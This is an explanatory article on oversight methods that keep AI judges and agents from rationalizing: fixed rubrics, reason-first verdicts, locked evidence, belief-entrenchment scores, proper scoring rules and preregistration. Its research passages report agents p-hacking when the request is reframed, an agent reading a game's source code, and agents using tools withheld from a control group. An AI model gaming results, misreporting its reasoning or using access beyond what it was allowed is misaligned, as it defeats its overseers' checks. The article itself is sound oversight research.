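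3. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. If an item concerns a single sentence, the judge has to quote it, and a program checks that the quoted words appear there.
4. The program converts the marks into a score for each trait. If a trait has five items marked 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the judge has given 6 of a possible 10 points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.
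5. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have already scored, converts the trait scores into a final score on the human scale.

In one example, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a program that sent volunteers overseas to help people after the Second World War. The judge gave the essay 2 for stating a clear position and 1 for explaining how the evidence supported it. It quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime" as evidence about the student's spelling. The trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final score was 4, the same as the human grader's. Software confirmed that all eight pieces of evidence came from the essay. This check can catch an invented quotation, but it doesn't test whether a genuine one justifies the score.

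Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with four judges on four tasks. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were on a set of summaries with Llama judges, where CheckEval, a simpler checklist method, did better (0.26 to 0.21 with the smaller Llama model, and 0.46 to 0.45 with the larger). But the comparison favored RULERS, because only it had used the 200 human scores. The researchers therefore gave the other methods the same calibration, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows those results, along with results for versions of RULERS that lacked either the fixed checklist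 or the cited evidence.

| Task | RULERS | Best other method, also calibrated | RULERS without the fixed checklist | RULERS without cited evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argumentative essays | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

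On the last two tasks, RULERS leads the best calibrated rival by about the statistical error or less. When calibrated on only 100 human scores, RULERS did worse on the summaries than both CheckEval and a judge that gave one overall score.

On argumentative essays, RULERS beat the best calibrated rival by 0.16, but most of that lead seems to come from something other than the lock, since removing the fixed checklist lowered its score by only 0.03. Scores fell on all four tasks, by 0.02 to 0.07, so the lock probably helps a little, though each drop was less than one and a half standard errors. The comparison also doesn't isolate the lock, because the version without it had to interpret the original rubric afresh and so lost the checklist as well.

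Essay length may explain part of the lead. In the worked example, the statistical model received the essay's length along with the trait scores, but for the rival methods it received only their final scores. Human graders tend to give longer essays higher marks, so length alone would help predict those marks.

A fixed checklist has other advantages for an overseer. Agreement with human scores changed little when Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the original rubric or paraphrased it. Students who dispute a grade can also see which items lost them points. The procedure uses about 4,800 tokens per argumentative essay, compared with 1,400 for a single overall score. But Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human graders, who have biases of their own, and did not test whether the checklist stops a judge from favoring particular students.

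### Reasons first or verdict first

A judge with a fixed rubric can still reach its verdict before it writes an explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, the written explanation cannot affect it, but the verdict can affect the explanation.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 228 computer hardware designs written as code, half of which were faulty. Most models rarely missed a fault, but two of them rejected more than half of the correct designs. By default, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. When they had to trace the logic step by step before giving a verdict, three models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate.

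To find out why, Mahmud tested the order and the instruction separately on those three models. Moving the reason before the verdict, with no instruction to trace the logic, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. When the models were told to trace the logic but still gave the verdict first, their output tripled in length and their accuracy fell by about 1 point. Once a model had stated a verdict, further reasoning rarely changed it.

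In 15 responses that gave the verdict first, the model contradicted itself. Gemma 4, for example, declared a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong function. When the reason came first, all 15 verdicts were right. An overseer who reads the explanation can catch these contradictions. It is more worrying when the model adjusts its explanation to fit a wrong verdict, because then there is no contradiction to find.

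Reasoning before the verdict can also reduce a judge's preference for its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often judges chose their own answer to a programming problem when that answer was the worse one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rate was 65% without reasoning and 21% with it. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it fell only from 44% to 35%.

The order of reason and verdict does not always matter. *CLEV* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders when models checked factual answers against a reference answer. That task requires little reasoning, so giving the reason first may have had little to add. In Mahmud's study, the order also made little difference for models that already reasoned at length before answering. Many of the strongest current models do this, so an overseer who uses one should expect a smaller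 gain from asking for the reason first.

While it reasons, the judge still sees any information that could bias it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight judges on 20 texts and found that information about an earlier evaluation lowered the ratings given by seven of them. A judge that has read someone else's low score can easily look for faults first and then give its verdict.

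### Locking the evidence

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure, Proof-Before-Preference. It has three stages, shown here for a judge that compares two summaries of a document.

1. Lock the evidence. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. Each note has to quote or point to a passage that supports it. The judge gives no verdict, and it cannot edit the notes later.
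2. Score. Using only the notes, the judge gives each summary 0 to 5 points on each criterion.
3. Rank. The judge adds up the scores, with equal weights unless told otherwise, and gives a verdict and a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

They compared this with two other procedures. In one, the judge gave a direct verdict and a short explanation. In the other, the prompt named the same four criteria but did not require the judge to lock anything. All three procedures allowed ties.

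To see whether irrelevant information affected the verdict, the researchers labeled the summaries as either written by a language model or made up of sentences that an older program had extracted from the document. They used five conditions.

- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- True: the judge sees the original labels.
- Flipped: the labels are the wrong way around.
- Placebo: the judge sees official-looking badges that carry no information.
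- Reveal-after: the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and can change its verdict.

In most of the tests, the same model wrote both summaries in a pair, as paraphrases of each other, so any large effect of the labels would be a mistake. This also means that even the "true" labels were wrong about one summary in each of these pairs. The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Gemma 2 9B, on 1,000 pairs. Each cell lists the number of ties, then the number of verdicts for the first summary and for the second.

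| Condition | Direct verdict | Criteria named | Evidence locked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | 0 ties, 540 to 460 | 840 ties, 97 to 63 | 937 ties, 34 to 29 |
| True | 0 ties, 1,000 to 0 | 215 ties, 680 to 105 | 925 ties, 39 to 36 |
| Flipped | 0 ties, 800 to 200 | 210 ties, 683 to 107 | 923 ties, 39 to 38 |
| Placebo | 0 ties, 960 to 40 | 240 ties, 540 to 220 | 928 ties, 39 to 33 |

The verdicts hardly changed between conditions when the judge locked its evidence, but adding labels changed hundreds of verdicts under the other two procedures. The other four judges showed a similar pattern. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs, chance cannot explain differences this large.

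### What the results leave open

The judges saw the labels while writing their notes, so the labels could have biased the notes, and the lock would have preserved that bias. The counts suggest that this rarely happened, but most verdicts were ties, so any bias would have been hard to detect.

A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 ties and the other 92. But a judge that called every pair a tie would have done better on these tests, and it would be useless to an employer who has to choose someone. The obvious next test is whether a judge that locks its evidence can still pick the better of two summaries that differ in quality. Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare a language model's summaries with much worse ones by extraction programs, and the judges nearly always chose the language model's. However, the researchers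 don't report how locking affected those verdicts.

Many of the ties may have come from the whole-number scoring alone. If two similar summaries both get 4, 4, 3 and 5, they tie. A judge that scored this way without locking its notes might have called about as many ties.

The reveal-after results look like the best evidence for locking, but the details for Mistral 7B make the high rate of changed direct verdicts hard to interpret. After seeing the true labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts, depending on the model, and only 5% to 22% of those based on locked evidence. When Mistral gave direct verdicts, it chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs with flipped labels and all 1,000 with true labels. Yet when it saw the flipped labels first and then the true ones, it changed 76% of its verdicts, moving away from the summary it always chose when the true labels were there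 from the start.

The labels' content cannot easily explain that. The judge may have taken the correction as a hint that its answer was wrong. Asking for a second verdict without changing the labels would have tested this. The smaller changes with locking are also partly a result of the design, because the judge has to base its second verdict on the same notes.

In the flipped condition, a judge that relied on the labels should have switched to the other summary, but most of the direct verdicts still favored the first one. The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent about which summary the flipped labels were supposed to favor. The labels seem to have affected the judges' verdicts, but it is less clear that the judges treated the labels as correct.

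### Does naming criteria make a judge worse?

Tapwal and colleagues also tried to influence the judges by altering the summaries. In a verbosity attack, they padded one summary with redundant sentences, and in a confidence attack, they made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. They report that judges that had criteria but did not lock their evidence did worse than judges that gave a direct verdict. If that is true in general, an employer who gives a model criteria without also making it lock its evidence would get worse verdicts than by asking for one directly.

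Their main measure is the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes toward the favored side:

share = movement toward the favored side / (movement toward it + movement toward the other side + movement toward ties)

Under the verbosity attack, this share was 0.90 to 0.97 for judges with criteria, 0.35 to 0.70 for direct verdicts and 0.00 to 0.18 with locked evidence. But a share does not show how many verdicts moved. In the test with true labels, for example, the labels moved 29% of Qwen2.5 7B's direct verdicts toward the favored summary and only 1% of its verdicts with locking, yet the shares were 1.00 and 0.77, which makes locking look nearly useless.

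The attack looks milder when measured by the size of the shifts. Padding moved 9 to 14 percentage points of verdicts toward the longer summary when judges had criteria, compared with 4 to 11 points for direct verdicts and at most 2 points with locking. Judges with criteria had called most pairs a tie, so over three quarters of their verdicts could shift toward the padded summary. Direct verdicts were already split about evenly, so only about half could. Of the verdicts that could shift, padding moved about the same share for judges with criteria as for direct verdicts.

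The paper describes the condition with criteria as reasoning before a decision, but the printed prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. Mahmud's results suggest that extra instructions do little for a judge that has to start with its verdict. So the attacks are good evidence that naming criteria is not enough, but only weak evidence that it makes a judge worse.

Locking did better than both alternatives on every measure of the attacks. But the five judges were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and they compared only summaries. Stronger models may resist labels and padding without locking, or they may write more selective notes.

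### One hiring decision with both procedures

Suppose the employer from the earlier examples is hiring a payroll manager. The model has committed in advance to weighting experience at 60% and education at 40%, and to giving one point of experience for each full year of paid payroll work.

The scores are the same as before. Applicant A has eight years of experience and 4 points for education, and applicant B seems to have five years and 9 points.

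A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4

B: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6

B wins, and the model can no longer change that by adjusting the weights.

However, one of B's five years was a placement in a payroll department, and the application does not say whether it was paid. If the model leaves that year out, B's total falls to 6.0 and A wins. Although the rule was specific, it did not determine the winner, so the model could still choose whichever applicant it favored.

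Locking the evidence makes that decision visible. The employer first removes the names and universities from the applications. The model copies the relevant words from each application into its notes, including B's description of the placement, and a program checks the quotations. The model stores its notes and uses them to decide whether the placement counts. The employer restores the names and universities only after that decision. If the model decides not to count the placement, but reverses that decision after the employer reveals that B went to a famous university, the employer can see the change and ask about it.

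Without the scoring rule, the model could record both applicants' experience and education perfectly in the locked notes and still choose the weights afterwards. Equal weights, the default in Proof-Before-Preference, would prevent that, but the employer may have good reasons to want different ones.

If only one procedure is practical, committing to criteria is usually better for judging many similar cases, such as applications for the same job or essays on the same topic. Evaluators write and check the criteria only once and apply the same standard to every case. Locking the evidence is better for an unusual case in which nobody can say beforehand what will matter, such as a review of an original research proposal. It works best when the biasing information, such as the author's name or an earlier reviewer's score, is separate from the evidence and can be withheld until the notes are final.

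When a task has a right answer, the judge can instead commit to its own solution before seeing the one it must grade. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, finds that this works well if the judge can solve the task, but can make matters worse if its solution is wrong. None of the 24 relevant judge configurations Gozel checked in popular evaluation software worked this way. An employer using this method to grade a payroll test should first check that the judge can pass the test.

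Setting criteria and locking notes before a verdict will not remove a bias that comes from the evidence itself. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score interview answers with a five-point rubric and then decide whether each candidate should advance. Candidates who hedged, with phrases such as "I think," got worse outcomes than candidates who sounded confident. A judge that locks its evidence would still quote those phrases in its notes. The employer could add a rule that tone does not count, but should then test the rule by giving the model the same answers with and without hedging.

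## Committing to probabilities and predictions

Locked criteria and notes let an employer check that a choice follows from the record, but not that the choice was a good one. If the model also commits to a probability or a prediction, the employer can score that commitment against later evidence or the outcome. Suppose the model reads an application and estimates a 70% chance that the applicant, if hired, will still be in the job after a year. It then reads a reference letter.

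### Why nobody should be able to predict a change of mind

Suppose 80% of people who stay for a year had a warm reference letter, as did 40% of people who leave sooner. Of 100 applicants like this one, 70 would stay, 56 of them with warm letters, and 30 would leave, 12 of them with warm letters. A warm letter should therefore raise the model's probability that the applicant will stay from 70% to 82% (56 of 68), and a cool one should lower it to 44% (14 of 32).

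Before opening the letter, the model has a 68% chance of ending at 82% and a 32% chance of ending at 44%. The average is 70%, exactly where it started. A rational reasoner expects evidence to change its mind but cannot say in which direction, on average. If it expected to end up at 75%, it would already have a reason to say 75%. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*:

E[change in belief | starting belief] = 0

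Rationalizing breaks this rule. If a reasoner treats every letter as support for the answer it already leans toward, its starting belief predicts which way that belief will change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. For each of many questions, they take the belief at the start (the prior, *b*), the belief at the end (the posterior) and the change between them (Δ*b*). The Martingale Score is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change from the prior:

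*M* = Σ(Δ*b* − mean Δ*b*)(*b* − mean *b*) / Σ(*b* − mean *b*)²

Here is the calculation for four questions. The average prior is 0.5 and the average change is zero.

| Prior | Posterior | Change | Prior minus average | Change × (prior minus average) | (Prior minus average)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
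| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | | 0.070 | 0.20 |

The slope is 0.070/0.20, or 0.35, so a prior that is 10 points higher goes with a change in belief that is 3.5 points higher. The martingale property requires a slope of zero, and He and colleagues call a positive slope *belief entrenchment*.

### Scores for six models

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They also judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. Finally, they decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The table shows the scores for step-by-step reasoning without any special prompt.

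| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

These small numbers apply to a single step of reasoning, and the effect can compound over several. If beliefs move away from 50% with a slope of 0.1 at every step, a belief of 60% reaches 66% after five steps. Of the six models, all now old, DeepSeek R1 was the only one trained to reason at length, and it was significantly less entrenched than the others overall.

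The researchers also told the models either to argue only for their existing belief or to consider that they might be wrong. In forecasting, the average score was 0.062 with the one-sided prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with the self-critical prompt. The prompts made no consistent difference in the other two areas. Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews with the one-sided prompt, where entrenchment should have been worst, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting any single score.

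A bigger problem is that GPT-4o, rather than the models themselves, supplied the beliefs. It read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability to every step, including the moment before the reasoning began. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer. Because it had already seen the whole chain when it assigned the prior, that prior was not a commitment. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 on about 20 problems each), but they may partly measure how persuasive GPT-4o found the reasoning. An employer should have the model state its own probability before it sees the evidence.

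He et al. found that more entrenched setups made worse forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. The link persisted when they controlled for the model, the prompt and other factors, but it did not appear in paper reviews.

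Entrenchment of this size probably did little to worsen the forecasts directly. Suppose a model starts at the correct probability, 80%, and takes five reasoning steps with a slope of 0.04, so that each step moves its forecast away from 50% by 4% of the current distance. It ends at about 86.5%, which adds only 0.004 to its expected Brier score. More likely, entrenchment and bad forecasts are both signs of poor reasoning.

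### What the slope can miss

The Martingale Score is calculated over a set of answers, so it can't show whether any single answer was rationalized. A model that reasons well may raise its estimate from 70% to 82% after reading a warm letter about an applicant, but a model that rationalizes might do the same. An employer could use the score to compare models over hundreds of applications, but not to challenge one hiring decision.

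A score of zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. A model that ignores every letter has a slope of zero because its belief never changes. A model that raises every probability by ten points, whatever it reads, also has a slope of zero, so anyone who reports the slope should also report the average change.

Random error in the prior also distorts the slope. If a model happens to state a prior that is too high, its next answer will probably be lower, and it will seem to have moved against its starting belief. Let *V* be the variance of the model's true priors and *N* the variance of the error in measuring them:

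measured slope = (true slope × *V* − *N*) / (*V* + *N*)

If true priors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the error has a standard deviation of 10, *V* is 0.04 and *N* is 0.01. A perfectly rational model then scores −0.2, and a model with a true slope of 0.25 scores zero. The employer can remove most of this bias by asking for the prior twice, in separate runs, and using one answer to calculate the change and the other to predict it. The true slope of 0.25 would then be measured as 0.2.

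Underconfidence causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a model assigns 60% to events that happen 70% of the time, and 40% to events that happen 30% of the time. After reasoning, it revises these probabilities to 70% and 30%. The slope is 1, far higher than anything in the table, even though every belief became more accurate and no rationalization occurred. The model violated the martingale property because its initial probabilities were underconfident. The slope alone cannot distinguish this model from one whose reasoning made it overconfident, so the employer also needs to know how the events turned out.

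*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) shows that if the martingale property holds across a series of answers a model gives to the same question, the model's belief settles toward a limit. That limit can serve as the model's considered view, though it can still be wrong.

### Scoring a probability against the outcome

The Brier score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that the applicant will stay scores 0.09 if she stays and 0.49 if she leaves.

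Suppose the model believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. By its own lights, it should expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right does not depend on the model's forecast. The first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual probability estimate. Scoring rules with this feature are called *proper*. Many natural-looking rules lack it, including the plain difference between forecast and outcome. The table shows the expected penalty under both rules for a model that estimates a 70% probability.

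| Stated probability | Brier score | Plain difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model scored by the plain difference between its stated probability and the outcome does best on average by claiming to be certain. An employer who used that rule to choose between models would favor the ones that exaggerate their confidence. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but it encourages honesty only if someone uses it to train or select models.

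It also takes many outcomes to distinguish honest forecasts from exaggerated ones. A model that estimates 70% but reports 90% scores worse than an honest one by an average of 0.04 per forecast. Chance can easily hide a difference that small, and the employer would need about 84 outcomes before the expected gap was twice its standard error. In hiring, the employer also learns how long people stay only if it hires them. If the model wrongly gives someone a 20% chance and the employer rejects them, nobody discovers the mistake. The employer can avoid this problem by having the model predict something that will be observed for every applicant, such as the result of a payroll test.

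A good Brier score doesn't show the model's reasons. The forecasting model described earlier sometimes changed its probability because of an article without changing its reasoning, but it could still have been accurate.

### Predicting the result of each action

Forecasts about employees take a year to resolve, but an agent that acts on a computer sees a result after every action. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which agents play unfamiliar visual games without instructions or a stated goal. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes software that makes an agent commit to a prediction before it moves.

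1. The agent writes a program that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen. This program is its theory of the game.
2. It tests the program on every move recorded so far.
3. It uses the program to plan a series of actions.
4. Before each action, the software runs the program to get a prediction.
5. The software takes the action and compares the new screen with the prediction. If they differ, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the agent the counterexample.

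Without a check on its predictions, an agent could carry on with a failing plan and explain away each surprise. Here the theory is code, so the agent can't reinterpret it after the fact, and it has to stop at the first wrong prediction. The agent can still patch the program to fit the surprise, but the patched program must then predict new moves.

Step 4 has a gap. The agent may leave parts of the screen unpredicted, which is sensible for something like a decorative animation. But if it predicts nothing at all, the software still takes the action and labels it unverified. If the program crashes, the software issues a warning and takes the action anyway. An agent can therefore follow a mistaken plan to the end as long as its theory yields no predictions.

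A designer could allow a limited number of unverified actions and report how many the agent used. Banning them entirely would not work, because an agent that has just started a new game has nothing to base a prediction on. A designer could also limit and report how often the employer's model declines to give a probability, since the model could otherwise avoid ever being wrong by declining whenever it was unsure.

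Correct predictions can mislead too. In one run, an agent found the game's source code, read all 2,172 lines, and finished with a perfect score and no wrong predictions. When Wu repeated the run without giving the agent access to the code, it scored 46.91 out of 100. In another game, the agent's program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded moves (99.7%), but the agent could not finish the last level because it was missing one rule about how a moving object is deflected. It found that rule only after Wu let it see the animation between moves.

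With Kepler, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on the 25 public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.97, both after practicing on the same games. Nobody knows how much the predictions contributed. Wu tried to run a comparison without Kepler's tools, but all six agents in the comparison group found the tools on the disk and used them. Wu also cites a much simpler setup, with an 11-line prompt, that scored 96.2 on its first attempt, so most of Kepler's scores may have nothing to do with committing to predictions.

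### Treating a rationale as a prediction

A rationale also implies predictions about the model itself. If a model's rationale for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, a reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly, and can check by asking it. Researchers call an explanation *counterfactually simulatable* if it lets an observer predict what the model would answer in altered cases.

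In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to free-form explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there do not commonly eat pork. The explanation was true and sensible, but anyone who relied on it would have expected GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, and it answered that it is not.

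Their main measure is precision, the share of altered cases where the model's answer matches what the explanation implies:

precision = matching answers / altered cases where the explanation implies an answer

Precision was about 80% on yes/no questions and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. When the researchers made the model justify the answer it had rejected, precision was 38%, compared with 83% for explanations of its real answers to the same questions. So the test can detect an argument for an answer the model rejected. It may be worse at detecting the more common kind of rationalization, where the explanation defends the model's real answer but misstates the reason for it.

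In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show how altering a prompt can decide between two explanations of a model's error. They asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some animation code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the error, or the surrounding code may have. The first explanation predicts that renaming the parameters will fix the error, and the second predicts that removing the other code will.

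| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 87% |
| Function alone, without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |

The names were to blame. Gemma had even traced the arithmetic correctly before it gave the wrong range.

### Do rationales help an observer predict the model?

Precision can flatter an explanation, because an observer who has seen only the model's answer may already predict most altered cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

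gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients with slightly different symptoms or two employees who might quit. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. If an explanation raised an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain was 0.10/0.30, or one third. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

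Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Depending on the model, explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 6% to 15% of cases. In a task about predicting income, this happened no more often when the two people differed in race, sex or age than when they did not, which is mildly reassuring for the employer. It happened more often when they differed in education or occupation.

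The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced larger gains, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from unrelated models. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. That may be true, but roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanations came from models with no access to how the answer was produced. Rationales seem mostly to show an observer how a sensible model would approach the task.

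Karvonen and colleagues got a less favorable result. They studied strange behavior in open-ended conversations, like the randomNum error, using five observers that ranged from a small model to Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary models' explanations of their own behavior helped none of the observers. After the researchers trained the models on thousands of tested explanations, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. When the researchers trained models to predict the effect of an edit with a yes or no, a model predicted itself no better than another model trained on the same records did.

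The two studies' results may differ because their tasks do. When a patient is described by a dozen features, a model has few possible reasons to choose from, so its explanation will probably name some that matter. A long conversation contains many details that could have triggered an odd response. Hiring falls somewhere in between, and a standard application form would bring it closer to the medical case.

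The form of the rationale may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an observer tried to predict how three small models would answer a new question about a passage. Seeing a model's chain of thought for an earlier question raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while an explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But another model's chain of thought also helped a good deal, and in one of the paper's examples the reasoning discusses what the new question asks about. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that reveals the answer to the new question.

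People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is less likely to be chance, and it is a bad sign for any protocol that relies on a person reading the rationale.

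### Training models to write predictive rationales

Developers could reward a model for reasoning that lets an observer predict its answers. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, with models of up to 235 billion parameters. They added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored one answer, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. They rewarded reasoning that admitted the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer and mentioned no influence when the cue had none.

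The training raised a score that combines both kinds of success by 35 points. When the altered cases were ordinary related questions without planted cues, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer, so a model trained to disclose the influence of a professor's recommendation might still not disclose the influence of a professor's warning. The training does not stop a model from following the cue, because it rewards disclosure.

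### Testing the employer's model on altered applications

An employer who can run the model on altered applications should first write down what the model's rationale implies for the results, because otherwise almost any result will seem to fit. The employer does not need an observer to guess the results, since running the model will show them.

Locked criteria make it easy to predict how a model's choice should change when the inputs change. In the payroll example, applicant B won by 6.6 to 6.4, with experience counting for 60% and education for 40%. If the model followed that rule, it should choose A if A had nine years of experience instead of eight, because A's total would rise to 7.0. It should still choose B if B's degree came from a less famous university and nothing else changed. The employer can run each version several times, in new conversations that contain the rule but not the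 earlier choice, since a model that sees its earlier choice may repeat it. If B loses when the university changes, then whatever the rationale said, the university influenced the choice.

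## Registering hypotheses and analyses for AI research agents

Scientists devised preregistration for people who analyze data and then explain what they found, and AI agents now do both. Suppose the employer asks an agent to find out from company records whether scores on the payroll test predict who stays for a year. The agent has to decide whether a dismissal counts as leaving, how to handle part-time staff, and whether to control for age. It can try hundreds of combinations of these choices in an afternoon, and the employer may see only one.

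### Do agents p-hack?

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, the data from four published papers that had found no effect. They ran 640 sessions with different instructions. When the researchers openly asked for a significant result, both agents refused and called the request misconduct. When the researchers presented the same request as a way of reporting uncertainty and asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates, both agents tried many analyses and returned the most favorable one. This search moved the estimates most in studies whose design left the most choices open.

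So the employer can't count on a refusal. Someone could ask for an upper estimate in good faith, and such an estimate is fine if it is labeled as one. It becomes p-hacking when the number is reported as the finding without that label.

An agent can also slant its conclusion without changing the statistics. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, describes a study in which a prompt that favored the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same analysis but left out decision rules that would have counted against the hypothesis.

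The post also describes a test of whether Codex could tell which published results reproduce. With a neutral prompt, it correctly identified 62.1% of the reproducible results and 90% of the irreproducible ones. With a confirmatory prompt, those figures were 74.1% and 60%. The confirmatory prompt therefore made a verdict of "reproducible" much weaker evidence that a result reproduces, lowering its likelihood ratio from 6.2 (0.621/0.10) to 1.9 (0.741/0.40).

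### One dataset, many conclusions

Agents disagree even when nobody pushes them toward a result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four models analyze three datasets: one on soccer referees and players' skin color, one from a randomized trial of AI help for programmers, and one from American election surveys. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left everything else to the agent. In the survey data, even the analyses that passed a validity check ranged from a negative effect to a positive one. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods and standard errors, and had combined the survey years differently.

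The researchers also varied the prompt. Some agents got a neutral description, some were told the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were told to look for support, either within normal practice or by outright p-hacking. The share of supportive conclusions differed by 34 percentage points in the survey data and 66 in the programming trial between agents told the hypothesis was implausible and agents told to p-hack. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible alone made only a modest difference.

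An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs in the three milder conditions, and 53% and 57% in the two that told agents to look for support. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between conditions but did not close it. The auditor could see every command and intermediate result, so an overseer with only the final report should expect to catch less.

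*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found similar disagreement among 150 Claude Code agents that tested six hypotheses about stock trading. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also differed consistently in method, so choosing a model is already an analytic choice.

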